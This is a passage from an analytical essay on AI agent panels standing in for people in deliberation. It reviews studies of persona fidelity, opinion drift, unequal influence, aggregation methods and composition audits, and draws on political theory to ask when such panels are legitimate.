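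If each juror simply chose one of the two answers, all five must have agreed on roughly 74 to 83 percent of the questions. Some of that agreement is legitimate, because one answer was often better. But if each juror had matched the human verdict 86 percent of the time, as the whole panel did, and their errors had been independent, two jurors would have agreed only 76 percent of the time. The jurors therefore tended to disagree with the human verdicts on the same questions. Replacing them with random sets from a pool of 50 personas changed accuracy by only 0.2 points on average.

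Personas improved the panel's accuracy from 81.3 to 85.1 percent and made the jurors' written reasons more varied. Such a panel could help collect considerations, but in a policy vote, five seats that nearly always agree add little to what one seat would provide. The model is several years old, so the 89.5 percent figure may not apply to current systems.

### Keeping a position during discussion

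The Korean researchers next put six personas in each room, with three on each side of a question according to their own survey answers. Each agent spoke once per round for three rounds and answered the survey privately after every round. Between 41 and 50 percent of agents changed sides, depending on the model. For comparison, the same personas also gave their three speeches without seeing anyone else's.

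The table shows GPT-6-sol's percentage support for one of the two policies. Every room started at 50 percent. The eighth question is missing because too few personas took the less popular side.

| Policy | Real Koreans | Model with no persona | All personas | After debate | After speaking alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment before growth | 68 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 |
| Stricter environmental enforcement | 54 | 18 | 43 | 42 | 33 |
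| Climate adaptation before energy transition | 70 | 1 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Renewables before recycling technology | 51 | 100 | 12 | 25 | 24 |
| More childcare before a better curriculum | 58 | 100 | 79 | 93 | 97 |
| Tax benefits before cash support | 56 | 0 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Looser housing-loan limits | 53 | 49 | 98 | 95 | 93 |

Speaking alone produced almost the same result as debating, so most of the movement would have happened without a discussion. In five of the six models, the average difference was less than half an agent per room. Other agents had some effect in individual rooms, mainly on environmental enforcement, the one question that had divided the personas.

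These debates followed the method of a 2024 study by Taubenfeld and colleagues, which found that simulated partisans drift towards the underlying model's own stance. Personas clearly still drift in current models, but the table suggests that they drift towards the majority view among the personas instead. Without a persona, GPT-6-sol chose climate adaptation 1 percent of the time, yet it chose adaptation for most of its personas, and its debates ended with 99 percent support for it. Other models followed this pattern less consistently. GPT-4.1-mini's debates ended with majorities for looser housing-loan limits, which most of its personas had opposed.

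Reminding an agent of its position largely stops the drift. When the first round included one extra line saying which side the agent supported, 0 to 27 percent of agents changed sides, depending on the model and how the researchers had assigned the sides. The company can therefore keep B's agent at B, but only by making it much less responsive to arguments. A reader won't be able to tell this from the transcript. Two judge models rated rooms where no agent changed sides at least as highly for justification, respect and engagement as rooms where nearly half did.

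Agents also give little weight to one another's arguments. The researchers showed agents the same argument against their position under different labels. GPT-6-sol's agents switched sides 18 percent of the time when the argument was labeled as another participant's, 34 percent when it was labeled as an expert's, 75 percent when it had no label, and 93 percent when it was labeled as the agent's own previous statement.

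The Shin-Kori agents failed to match the real panel for similar reasons. The real panel's support for resuming construction barely changed over three days of deliberation, from 59.3 to 59.2 percent. The agents ended between 31 and 49 percent, so all six models produced a majority for halting. When the agents spoke alone instead of debating, the results were within nine points of those from the debates. The simulation lacked the real event's experts and moderators, which may account for some of the difference, but the agents' opinions already differed from the real panel's before the discussion began.

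*The Deliberative Deficit* asks whether a group's reasons and policy choices become more consistent. Its measure, the Deliberative Reason Index, compares how similarly two members rate the considerations with how similarly they rank the policies:

DRI = 1 − 2 × average over all pairs of |correlation of ratings − correlation of rankings|

If every pair of members had a correlation of 0.6 on considerations and 0.2 on policies, the index would be 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. Members can score highly while disagreeing, as long as differences in their reasons correspond to differences in their choices.

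Real assemblies raised the index by 0.099 on average. Agents with detailed instructions on how to deliberate raised it by about 0.029, a gain too uncertain to rely on, even though their discussions scored about as well as human ones for courtesy and reasoning. The index did not improve in the pilot with value profiles. The agents came to agree more about the considerations but not about the policies, whereas members of real assemblies came to agree more about both, with the larger increase on policies.

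The paper interprets this as agents adjusting their reasons to fit fixed preferences. The numbers are also consistent with agents conceding each other's points while keeping the policy their profile implied. The pilot had only 60 discussions on three topics, and the models in the main study, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, are about a year old.

### Why equal seats do not give equal influence

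An agent can affect a recommendation without persuading any other agent, because the discussion still has to be turned into a recommendation. In Anthis and colleagues' system, a separate agent called the Policy Writer drafts the policy and revises it during the discussion.

The researchers first let agents write rules freely, but the personas were too easy to satisfy, and every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. Personas found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90 percent of the time, but they also found it in another group's policy 69 percent of the time. The researchers therefore switched to a task with unavoidable trade-offs, in which five agents divided a budget among four priorities. For privacy, for instance, the priorities were consent, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data and personal ownership of data.

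They ran 5,947 of these discussions and measured influence as 100 minus the total variation distance, in percentage points, between a persona's preferred budget and the final one. A score of 100 means the group adopted the persona's budget exactly.

Each agent received random instructions about how to behave. Agents had more influence when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated their preferences as numbers or spoke later. Whether they argued analytically or through personal stories made no difference. Among the underlying models, Claude-Opus-5 had the most influence and Mistral-Large the least, with GPT-5.6-Sol, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3 in between.

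Anthis and colleagues report the sizes of these effects from a repeat of the experiment with 6,000 discussions among five Gemini models. Final budgets scored an average of 75.0 for personas in the group and 68.8 for personas in other groups discussing the same topic, so having a seat was worth about 6.2 points. The table compares this with the gains from behaviour, position and model, assuming that the effects of length and cooperativeness are constant across their ranges.

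| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Instructed to write 100 words per message instead of 5 | 3.4 |
| Cooperativeness of 1 instead of 10 | 3.1 |
| Stating preferred numbers | 2.5 |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.8 |
| Most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.3 |

Writing at length can thus add more than half as much influence as having a seat. This affects the choice of profiles, because a profile may determine how an agent talks as well as what it wants. If the privacy campaigner's profile describes someone blunt and the school nurse's describes someone conciliatory, the campaigner may get a larger say even though each has one seat. Agents that exaggerated their preferred numbers did worse than honest ones in the main experiment and about the same in the repeat.

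### Possible remedies

Equal turns are not enough, since each agent in these experiments already sent one message per round. Anthis and colleagues suggest speaking budgets, such as letting each agent contribute up to ten times at any point, but have not tested them. Longer messages would still have an advantage under a budget that counts messages. A word limit addresses the measured effect of length more directly, though it may disadvantage perspectives that take longer to explain.

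Random speaking order is fair on average over many discussions, but in any single discussion one agent still speaks last. If the company runs only one discussion, it could have the agents answer simultaneously. This removes the advantage of speaking late, but some models can still be much less willing than others to change their answers. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had three models decide who was at fault in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit. When two models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 revised its first verdict in at most 3.1 percent of disputes, while its opponents revised theirs in 28 to 41 percent. When the models took turns, GPT-4.1 readily followed earlier speakers. Those models are now old, but the newer ones Anthis and colleagues used were still sensitive to speaking order.

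Running every agent on the same model eliminates differences in influence between models but reduces variety. In *Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026), seven evaluators with assigned values read a debate and ranked three policies. On child welfare, the most popular policy got an average of 5.6 first-choice votes out of seven when all the evaluators shared a model, and 4.5 when each had a different one. On housing, the figures were 4.5 and 3.4.

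However, that variety came partly from the models and not from the values. Three of the evaluators had the same instruction to put security first. A stronger model judged whether the evaluators' reasoning reflected their assigned values. It gave one of these three about 0.97 out of 1 and another only 0.59, because the lower-scoring evaluator often argued about performance instead. Using different models also changed the outcome. Public housing won 23 of 25 housing debates with a single model. With seven models, it won only 12 of 35, while rent control won 15. Sela used small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the effect may be weaker in larger ones. A company that wants several models could rotate them among the profiles over many runs, so that the most persuasive model doesn't always represent the same outlook.

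Secret ballots protect agents from pressure when they vote. None of these experiments compared secret with open voting, but Sela's evaluators voted without seeing one another's rankings. An earlier version of the system had shown them each other's criticisms, and many switched to whichever policy nobody had criticised. A secret ballot also gives every seat an equal vote if the panel is choosing among fixed options. It cannot undo the effect of a one-sided discussion or correct agents that started with the wrong opinions.

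### Turning a discussion into a recommendation

The method of producing the final text also affects whose views end up in it. On Habermolt, agents write candidate statements and rank all of them. The Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the candidates in pairs, then selects a winner. Low and colleagues compared this with nine alternatives on ten of the site's discussions.

Two judge models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the results. Representativeness is how often the judge rated a statement as a better fit for an agent's user than the baseline, a statement that a single model wrote from all the opinions. The baseline scores 0.50 by definition. Actionability runs from 1 for a bare principle to 5 for a drafted policy. Each cell gives the GPT judge's score first.

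| Method | Representativeness | Actionability |
|---|---|---|
| One model writes the statement | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| Same, told to be specific | 0.26 / 0.87 | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Same, told to take the strongest position | 0.42 / 0.71 | 1.7 / 1.1 |
| Agents write and rank, Schulze method | 0.62 / 0.93 | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| Agents write and rank, Bradley–Terry model | 0.57 / 0.88 | 2.3 / 1.6 |
| One model writes 15 varied options, agents rank | 0.24 / 0.36 | 2.3 / 1.8 |
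| One model writes 15 minority positions, agents rank | 0.14 / 0.23 | 1.9 / 1.3 |
| Each agent writes from its own opinion, agents rank | 0.20 / 0.37 | 1.8 / 1.5 |
| Same options, judge picks most acceptable of top three | 0.23 / 0.42 | 1.9 / 1.3 |
| Same options, judge picks most disagreeable | 0.13 / 0.11 | 1.9 / 1.2 |

Low and colleagues conclude that representativeness and actionability trade off, because naming a deadline or an official loses some agents' support. Their method was the most representative, and the single model told to be specific was the most actionable.

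The trade-off depends heavily on the judge. GPT scored the specific statement at 0.26 for how well it suited people, much lower than the baseline, but Claude scored it at 0.87. By Claude's scores, it was nearly as representative as the Schulze winner and about twice as actionable. The comparison also somewhat favours Habermolt's own method, because its statements developed over weeks, while the eight methods that did not use the site's statements and rankings had one attempt. The stronger result is that both judges preferred the statements that agents wrote and ranked themselves to those from all five methods in which agents or a judge chose from a separate set of options.

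All ten methods end with a single statement, so a reader can't tell how many agents opposed it or why. KITA AI, the advisory system that Mayoral-Macau and colleagues built, reports disagreement as one of its results. Each agent presents its proposal as a structured argument, and any objection must quote the claim it attacks. If nobody answers an objection, the system treats the point as conceded. It then works out which proposals survive and assesses them under several value systems, including the UN Sustainable Development Goals.

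This suits a panel whose job is to list considerations, although Mayoral-Macau and colleagues give no evidence yet that it improves decisions. The rule about unanswered objections could also reproduce the inequality in speaking, because an agent that attracts many objections may not have room to answer them all and may appear to concede points that its supporters would defend.

*Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) suggests using the kind of disagreement to decide what to do next. Some disagreements should go to a human reviewer, while others mean the system needs more information first. If the pharmacist and the parent disagree about how dangerous a medicine is, the company can look up the evidence. If they disagree about whether a teenager should be able to ask in private, more facts may not settle it, and the company should give both positions to whoever is responsible for the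 decision.

### Auditing the effective composition

A report of agreement or disagreement means little if the agents had stopped representing their profiles. The company should therefore record the panel's effective composition, meaning the positions its agents actually hold, and compare it with the quotas both before and after the discussion. Suppose its quotas for six seats require three agents who want the chatbot to refuse, two who would allow general information and one who would also allow advice on doses. An audit might find this:

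| Position | Quota | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| General information | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Advice on doses | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One agent had the wrong position before the discussion began, so the fault lies in the profile or the model. A second moved to the wrong position during the discussion. The company should also check each agent's position, because the totals would look correct even if an agent from each side had swapped positions.

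The questions have to be private, and the profile must not contain the answers. An agent told that it supports refusal will probably say so, which shows only that it can follow instructions. A better test uses questions that the people behind the profile have answered but the agent hasn't seen. The company should ask each question several times, with the options in random order. When the Korean researchers repeated their survey without discussion, between 5 and 30 percent of answers changed, depending on the model.

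Deliberation is supposed to change some minds, so a change of position after the discussion isn't necessarily an error. To find out whether the other agents' arguments caused it, the company can have the same agents speak alone and then ask for their positions again. If an agent's position changes just as much without hearing the others, the discussion did not persuade it.

To measure influence, the company can replace one agent with a second copy of another and rerun the discussion. It should compare the new recommendation with those from several reruns of the original panel, because recommendations can vary even when the panel stays the same. If replacing the only agent who favours advice on doses never makes a difference, the discussion includes that outlook but the recommendation isn't influenced by it.

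A separate model can also check whether each agent's reasons fit its profile. Sela used one that scored the reasons without seeing the votes, and a second judge largely agreed with its scores (correlations of 0.74 and 0.88 on the two topics). These scores are useful for finding weak agents but risky as voting weights. When Sela weighted the evaluators' rankings by them, the winner changed in 19 of 35 housing debates, partly because the models that stayed closest to their assigned values happened to favour the same policy.

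Asking people to correct the agents that represent them is worthwhile, but it won't replace an audit. Only eight of the 91 people whose Habermolt agents had submitted an opinion ever revised one.

If an agent fails before the discussion, the company can rewrite its profile or use a substitute from a list drawn in advance. As with the draw, the company should set the rules beforehand, including the pass mark, and make no replacements after it has seen a recommendation. If the panel's composition shifts during the discussion, the company should publish all three columns of the table with the recommendation, so that readers know if, for example, a panel advertised as three, two and one had become five, one and none when it decided.

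## Legitimacy to the people represented

Suppose the chatbot company's panel passes its audit and recommends that the chatbot refuse teenagers' questions about doses. A teenager refused an answer may still ask why a discussion among six programs should decide what she can find out.

Someone asked to accept a rule wants a good reason to do so. Surveys can measure whether people perceive the rule as legitimate, but that perception doesn't guarantee that such a reason exists. Germann, in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* (2025), cites evidence that the Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 over-represented better-off and highly educated people, and notes that this received little attention in the Irish media. Public approval of that assembly is therefore weak evidence that its composition was sound. An AI panel could have the opposite problem if people dismissed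 a careful procedure just because the panel's members were machines.

Some theorists, such as Michael Saward, do connect legitimacy with acceptance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains that he treats representation as a claim that somebody makes and others accept or reject. He considers a claim provisionally legitimate if enough of the people it concerns accept it under reasonable conditions for judging it. By that standard, the company cannot legitimately claim that an agent speaks for teenagers unless teenagers have heard of the agent and are free to reject it.

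### What makes someone a representative

Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) distinguishes four views of representation. On the formal view, a representative is someone others have authorised and can hold to account. On the descriptive view, she resembles the people she represents. On the symbolic view, they accept her as standing for them, and on the substantive view, she acts in their interest. Pitkin gives most weight to acting in people's interest while staying responsive to what they want.

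Representing someone is therefore different from imitating him. Pitkin imagines going to a financial conference on behalf of Jones, who is bad with numbers. Jones himself would give up in despair and probably make the wrong decision, but his representative has no duty to do the same. This example shows a limit of fidelity, which measures how closely an agent says what the person would say. If a parent misunderstands how two medicines interact, an agent with perfect fidelity would repeat the mistake and could serve that parent badly.

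Another difficulty is that an agent that corrects the parent's mistake is using its own judgment on her behalf. Political theorists have long argued over whether representatives should be delegates, who follow instructions, or trustees, who decide for themselves what is best. Pitkin allows a representative to depart from people's wishes only if they don't object to what the representative does in their name, and the parent can't object unless she knows what the agent said.

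The company could also claim that its panel represents discourses, meaning shared sets of assumptions and judgments, rather than people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer argue that international bodies such as the World Trade Organization are better understood this way because they could never include everyone they affect. A panel of six outlooks fits this description well. The company would then need to show that it had included the important arguments, which is easier than showing that it had the public's authority, but it could no longer say that the public had spoken.

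### Who consented, who can correct and who answers

If the company does claim to represent people, how strong the claim is depends on where each profile came from.

| Who holds the seat | Who agreed to it | Who can correct what it says | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected politician | The voters | The voters, at the next election | The politician |
| Assembly member | The member | The member | The member and the organisers |
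| Agent briefed by its user | The user | The user | The company running it |
| Agent built from a survey record | Nobody, unless the survey asked | The designer | The designer |
| Invented persona | Nobody | The designer | The designer |

Agents briefed by their users have the best claim to legitimacy. Low and colleagues let Habermolt's users edit or withdraw anything their agents wrote. They contrast this with simulations, where the people portrayed cannot see or correct what the system does.

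Requiring consent, however, brings back the self-selection of human assemblies, because people who ignore invitations will probably ignore requests for permission too. The company must then either leave out the people who never reply or speak for them without permission.

The philosopher Wendy Salkin has studied informal representatives, people whom an audience treats as speaking for a group even though they weren't elected or formally chosen. Some are conscripted, meaning they don't know about the role or don't want it. A survey respondent is in much the same position if the company turns her answers into an agent, because the panel then treats the opinions she gave a pollster as those of thousands of strangers.

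According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Salkin sets four conditions for treating someone as a group's representative. It must be reasonable to believe that they know enough to speak for the group, they must be willing, the group must have authorised them or be such that it would, and there must be no other decisive reason against it. Fidelity tests bear only on knowledge. Willingness has no clear meaning for an agent, so the company would have to ask the respondent instead. The authorisation condition is more helpful to defenders of AI representation, because it is enough that the group would give its authorisation. The company could show a sample of teenagers the agent meant to speak for them and ask whether they would authorise it.

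Salkin also describes when an outsider may be the right person to speak. Members of the group may have no access to the discussion, may find the task too burdensome, or may be exposed to harm if they speak. A teenager who takes psychiatric medication may not want to say so in front of strangers, and an agent could raise her concerns without identifying her. Anthis and colleagues add that agents could discuss confidential information that a company or government cannot share with the public. These are good reasons to use a stand-in, although a human advocate could often fill that role too.

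Accountability is harder to provide. It can mean that people can punish a representative, or that she has to explain herself to them. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge has argued that sanctions often don't work, and that voters may do better to choose someone who already wants what they want and then expect explanations. Neither approach suits an AI agent. Nobody can punish it, and it represents people's views because the company instructed it to, not because it was already committed to them. It can explain its vote, but the explanation is also generated text and may not describe what produced the vote. The company therefore has to answer for the agent, and should name a person to do so.

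### What resemblance adds

Resemblance might make up for some of this. Many theorists reject it as a basis for representation because they think what representatives do matters more than what they are like. Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, defends it when members of a group distrust outsiders, when the group's interests are not yet fully worked out, when society has regarded its members as unfit to rule, or when past discrimination has left them with little attachment to the political system.

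Her argument rests on shared experience, which an agent doesn't have. An agent with the profile of a Black teenager resembles a real one only in what it says, which will do little to reassure people who already distrust the institution that wrote the profile. Experience matters most when a group's interests are unsettled, as they are on the question of what a chatbot should tell teenagers about medication. Someone who has lived through similar things can react to a proposal nobody foresaw, whereas an agent has to extrapolate from answers to older questions. An agent also doesn't show that members of the group can govern, since none of them is governing.

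An agent can still supply information. Mansbridge grants that right-handed people can learn much of what left-handers think by reading and by talking to them, so a well-informed outsider may be good enough when a committee discusses the design of surgical instruments. In *Contingent Yes Revisited* (2023), she holds that people should put more effort into achieving resemblance when the need for it is greater.

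For Mansbridge, the greatest drawback of choosing representatives by group is essentialism, the assumption that all members of a group share some essential nature. The philosopher Iris Marion Young gave the example of a Latino representative who speaks for straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian ones. The risk is especially high with personas, because each one turns a group into a single character, and language models already tend to make members of a group too alike. Mansbridge also warns that voters can too readily assume that a representative who resembles them is serving their interests. A persona with a name and a convincing life story could have the same effect on readers of the panel's report.

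### Lotteries and the objection to deference

A fair lottery may also be a source of legitimacy. In *Debating Sortition* (Hennig, Lafont and colleagues, 2023), Brett Hennig, who co-founded the Sortition Foundation, argues that elections produce governments unlike the people they govern. Landemore, who also argues that more varied groups reason better, values the equal chance of holding power that a lottery gives. The political theorists Peter Stone and Oliver Dowlen emphasise that a lottery selects people for no reason at all, which keeps out bad reasons such as favouritism and bribery. In the debate with Hennig, Samuel Bagg argues that even a randomly chosen body too small to be representative can help to prevent powerful groups from capturing the state.

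When AI agents fill the seats, Landemore's argument about reasoning depends on whether the agents really think differently, which can be tested. Her argument about power no longer applies, because nobody receives any power. A person not chosen for a citizens' assembly can still say that she might have been in the room, using her own judgment, whereas the AI panel's lottery could only have drawn a description of her.

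Stone and Dowlen's argument partly holds, because a public draw still prevents the company from picking a convenient profile at the last moment. But the company also chooses the model and may write the profiles, and its bad reasons can influence that work before the draw. Bagg's argument has the same weakness. Whoever controls the underlying model can influence every member of the panel at once, even though nobody can win over an agent with dinners or job offers.

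The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects even to human assemblies if they have the power to decide. She argues that such an assembly lets a tiny number of people think and decide while everyone else can only "blindly defer". The public cannot hold the members accountable or set their agenda. She isn't persuaded by the promise of better decisions either, because a policy on vaccines or the climate works only if millions of people cooperate, and somebody still has to convince them. Lafont supports assemblies that help the wider public form its own opinions.

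She also rejects the reply that people can trust an assembly because it mirrors them. The members have studied the evidence and listened to each other, so by the end they may think quite differently from the people outside. Defenders answer that this change in views is the purpose of deliberation, and that the members respond to new information much as others like them would have.

The objection is stronger against an AI panel that makes decisions, because no citizens do the thinking, not even the few who would in an assembly. The defenders' answer is also harder to defend, since it assumes that members respond to evidence as the people they resemble would. In the Korean simulation of the nuclear reactor debate, the agents reached the opposite conclusion from the real panel.

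Some features of an AI panel could reduce blind deference. The company can publish the full transcript, and outsiders can rerun the discussion with different members or put new objections to the agents. Few people will do so, but journalists, schools and campaign groups might. Giving everyone an agent would also remove the exclusion Lafont complains of, though people would then defer to their own agents as well as to the group. Her objection has little force against a panel that only publishes arguments for the public to consider, which is close to the role she wants assemblies to play.

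### Acceptance of human assemblies

Many people outside an assembly don't share Lafont's worry. Van Dijk, Pow and Marien report in *How minipublics can help democracy* that people who see an assembly's members as "people like them" are more supportive of the assembly and its conclusions. This finding comes from a survey, published in 2020, of 1,018 people in Northern Ireland after a one-day assembly on whether the region should leave the UK. People who saw politicians as unlike themselves also tended to regard assemblies as more legitimate. These are correlations, so people who already liked the idea of an assembly may have been more likely to see its members as similar to themselves.

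Germann tested the effect of an assembly's composition by asking 1,308 people in Ireland to read about an invented decision on a basic income of €200 a week for every adult. One group read that parliament had decided alone. The others read that an assembly had first made a recommendation. This assembly either mirrored the population or had too many graduates, or too many people who disagreed with the reader about basic income, by 5 or 20 percentage points. Germann made the decision always go against the reader's own view, because people who get what they want tend to accept any procedure.

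An assembly that mirrored the population made the process seem fairer and the decision easier to accept, by about 0.6 standard deviations each. The gains fell by roughly half when a group's share of seats was 5 percentage points off its share of the population, and larger gaps could remove them. On a panel of 40, 5 points is two seats. On the company's panel of six, rounding alone can leave a group up to 8 points off.

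The effect may differ in size elsewhere, and Kalayci and colleagues note that studies of composition have produced mixed results. Pow's *Mini-Publics and the Wider Public* found that varying how an assembly was selected and who was eligible had no overall effect on perceived legitimacy in Northern Ireland, though individuals reacted differently. The two experiments are compatible, since people may care little about the selection method and still object to a panel that leans against them. Germann also gave his readers exact figures, which the public rarely sees. A company may therefore win less acceptance by publishing its panel's composition than by hiding it, although publishing gives it a better claim to legitimacy.

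All three studies concern human assemblies. An AI agent can have a teenager's politics and her opinion on the issue, the attributes people most want a representative to share, but it is unknown whether she would see the agent as a person like her.

### When people have an agent of their own

The best evidence on how people feel about AI representation comes from Anthis and colleagues, who preregistered their hypotheses and tested them on 746 people in the US. Each participant went through three processes in random order, each on a different AI policy topic and each ending with a budget divided among four priorities. In one, participants discussed the budget themselves with four AI agents that played other people. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and then joined the discussion on their behalf. In the remaining one, a single AI interviewed the participant, read four simulated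 interviews and wrote the budget alone.

When participants compared the three processes at the end, their average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for speaking for themselves, 6.9 for having an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. Anthis and his co-authors report that agents closed 68 percent of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and speaking for oneself, and 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68 percent matches the result from the questionnaire filled in after each process. The other two measures of satisfaction give lower figures, as shown in the table, which lists each advantage over the single AI in standard deviations. Rounding could shift the table's last column by a few points.

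| Measure | Having an agent | Speaking for oneself | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Satisfaction, comparison at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction, ratings during each process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness, questionnaire after each process | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

Agents did better than the single AI on every measure, so people seem to value having something that speaks for them. On fairness, the difference between having an agent and speaking for oneself was small enough to be due to chance.

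Participants generally thought that their agents had represented them accurately, and differences in accuracy explained almost none of the remaining satisfaction gap, so more accurate agents might not close it. Some comments suggest that people missed having control. One participant wrote of having "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview", and another felt that the agent had been "steamrolled". Participants also revised their own budgets slightly less when an agent spoke for them, by 13.9 percentage points compared with 15.4, which gives some support to the worry that people who delegate a discussion learn less from it. But some people who spoke for themselves struggled to keep up with the AI agents.

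Participants split evenly when asked to choose between having an agent and having a discussion with other people, but they had not tried the discussion. Eighty percent were moderately or extremely worried that someone could manipulate such a system.

The sample may have been unusually comfortable with AI. Its quotas covered age, gender, race and politics but not attitudes to AI, and people who liked AI or used it more were more satisfied with all three processes. In *Who is the public?*, Dai (2026) questions whom paid online participants represent, since such studies typically pay less than the minimum wage in 30 US states. She also mentions polling that found Americans mostly negative about AI. A sample that favored AI would affect the overall scores more than the comparison between processes, because every participant tried all three.

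A more important limit for the company is that every participant had an agent that had interviewed them. The other members of the discussion were invented, so the experiment left no real person off the panel. It therefore doesn't show that the millions of people without a seat would accept what six agents decided. An experiment like Germann's could test this by telling people that an AI panel with no agent for them had reached a decision they disliked, then comparing their reactions with reactions to decisions by a human assembly and by the company alone.

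### Adding absent people to a human assembly

AI personas can also join a discussion among people. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) tested this in a three-day assembly of 19 students on how their university should reduce its carbon emissions. The students had volunteered rather than being chosen by lot, so they were young, educated and already keen on the subject. During a one-hour session, a program transcribed their conversations and generated three personas whose views were missing, including at least one with little interest in sustainability. The students read each persona's biography, chose one, and saw its objections and its suggestions of what they had overlooked.

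The students liked the personas best for starting discussions about missing perspectives. After meeting Tony, a fictional small-business owner, one student said it was not that he didn't care about climate change but that "he can't afford to care about it". Two groups added questions about small businesses to their lists for an expert panel, and these closely followed questions the personas had suggested. Most of the personas' questions didn't make the lists, and some students found them too general or repetitive.

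The students also reported more empathy with people who disagreed with them, but they had spent the day in other discussions, so the personas may not have caused the change. Fulay and Roy had no comparison group. Having students take turns arguing for a small business might have worked as well as the personas, although the idea for the tool came from an earlier assembly where students had found such role-play difficult.

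One student feared that the tool could "stifle diverse voices" by acting as a poor substitute for bringing those people in. Some personas represented facilities staff at the students' own university, whom the organisers could have invited. When a real person is available, a persona replaces them, even if everyone calls it a supplement. Fulay and Roy did not ask small business owners or university staff what they thought of how they were portrayed. The abstract of a later version of *The Empty Chair* reports doubts about whether language models can portray under-represented groups accurately, and stresses that personas should complement real participation.

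The case for personas is strongest when absent people would otherwise not be represented at all. Most discussions in companies and universities will never have a lottery or a budget for recruiting members, and an imperfect reminder of absent people may be better than none. Critics worry that an organisation will later find personas cheaper than recruitment and stop trying to recruit. Before creating any personas, the organisation could guard against this by recording whom it invited and why they were absent.

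How the tool presents its personas also matters. Some students valued the detailed biographies because they made a problem feel real. The student who feared a poor substitute would have preferred a plain list of missing points, which would not be presented as anyone's voice. Fulay and Roy recommend presenting the tool as a way to start discussions rather than as the embodiment of a person or community.

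### People whom surveys miss and people who object

In the debate with Hennig and colleagues, participation researcher Sonia Bussu points out that random invitations miss homeless people, many immigrants and others who are not on the electoral register or are in transit. People from communities that have experienced discrimination may throw the invitation away because they distrust the sender. Surveys have similar gaps, so a designer who wants to include these people has few records for building a profile and few answers to check the agent against. As a result, often nobody can tell whether an agent accurately represents the groups that an AI panel could help most.

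The company could ask organisations that work with such a group to arrange a few interviews, though advocacy organisations sometimes neglect their own worst-off members. If it can't reach anyone, it could list the concerns it thinks the group might have, label them as guesses, and report that the group had no representative. This list would be less vivid than a persona, but it wouldn't give readers the impression that the group was consulted.

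People who do learn of their portrayal should be able to object to it. Fulay and Roy warn that people with no control over how they are depicted could feel misrepresented, and that a poor portrayal may lead others to think less of their views. Similarly, in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026), Beth Simone Noveck argues that when governments use AI to summarise public comments, the results should be traceable to what people said and open to challenge by those they represent.

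Legitimacy is fairly simple to establish for an agent based on one person. The company can show her the profile and what the agent said, and let her correct or withdraw it. Withdrawals would bias the pool if the people who distrust AI were the most likely to leave, so the company should report how many people withdrew.

Approval is harder to get for a profile of a whole group, because no single member has the authority to give it. If one teenager says the agent is too timid and another says it is too reckless, both may be describing themselves correctly. The company could ask several teenagers to review the profile separately and then publish their disagreements, or split the profile if the objections follow a clear pattern. Objectors should not have a veto, because a parents' organisation might dislike an agent that voices a harsh opinion many parents hold, and removing the agent would make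 the panel less accurate. The company should have to answer each objection, with survey evidence if it has any, and someone outside the company should settle any remaining disputes.

### A seat, a share or a chance for a small minority

If the company convenes its panel of six only once, it cannot rotate seats. It can then treat an outlook held by 5 percent of the public in one of three ways: leave it out, give it a 30 percent chance of a seat, or guarantee it a seat, which gives it more than three times its share of the votes.

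Mansbridge's democratic theory supports the distinction between listing considerations and making decisions. She argues that a body trying to understand a question should ideally include someone who can speak for every group with something relevant to add, but that when interests conflict and the body has to vote, each group should have power in proportion to its numbers. On an AI panel, an outlook held by 5 percent of the people represented could therefore have a full turn to speak and a vote worth 5 percent.

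Mansbridge thinks that, in practice, disadvantaged groups often need more than one representative even for discussion. Several members may develop ideas together, find the courage to voice an unpopular view, convince others that it is widely held, and cover more than one committee. Most importantly, in her view, they can show that the group disagrees within itself. Some of these reasons matter less for AI agents, because the company can copy an agent into as many committees as it likes and can state how many people hold a view. An agent also needs no courage, although a model may still give way to the majority. But one agent cannot easily represent a group's internal disagreements, so a minority with two distinct positions should have two speakers who share its vote.

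A panel cannot guarantee every small group a voice, and Mansbridge would leave out some views because they are useless or harmful. She suggests asking whether a group has fewer representatives than chance would give it, whether its members consider themselves able to represent themselves, and whether dominant groups have ever deliberately made that difficult. If all three answers are yes, the group is a good candidate for reserved seats. The second question poses a problem for designers of AI panels, because a company should invite people who think they can represent themselves before it writes an agent for them.

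A lottery is easiest to defend when several small groups have equally good claims to a seat and the panel has room for only one. It treats them alike and prevents the company from choosing the most agreeable group.

A minority may have little reason to accept the result even if it has a guaranteed voice and a proportional vote. Teenagers who take medication, for example, would find little comfort in always being heard first if they lost every vote. Mansbridge thinks proportional voting comes close to being legitimate only where alliances shift from issue to issue or groups share power, and where minorities have strongly protected rights. For the company, this means keeping some decisions from the panel, such as whether to tell a teenager how to get help in an emergency.
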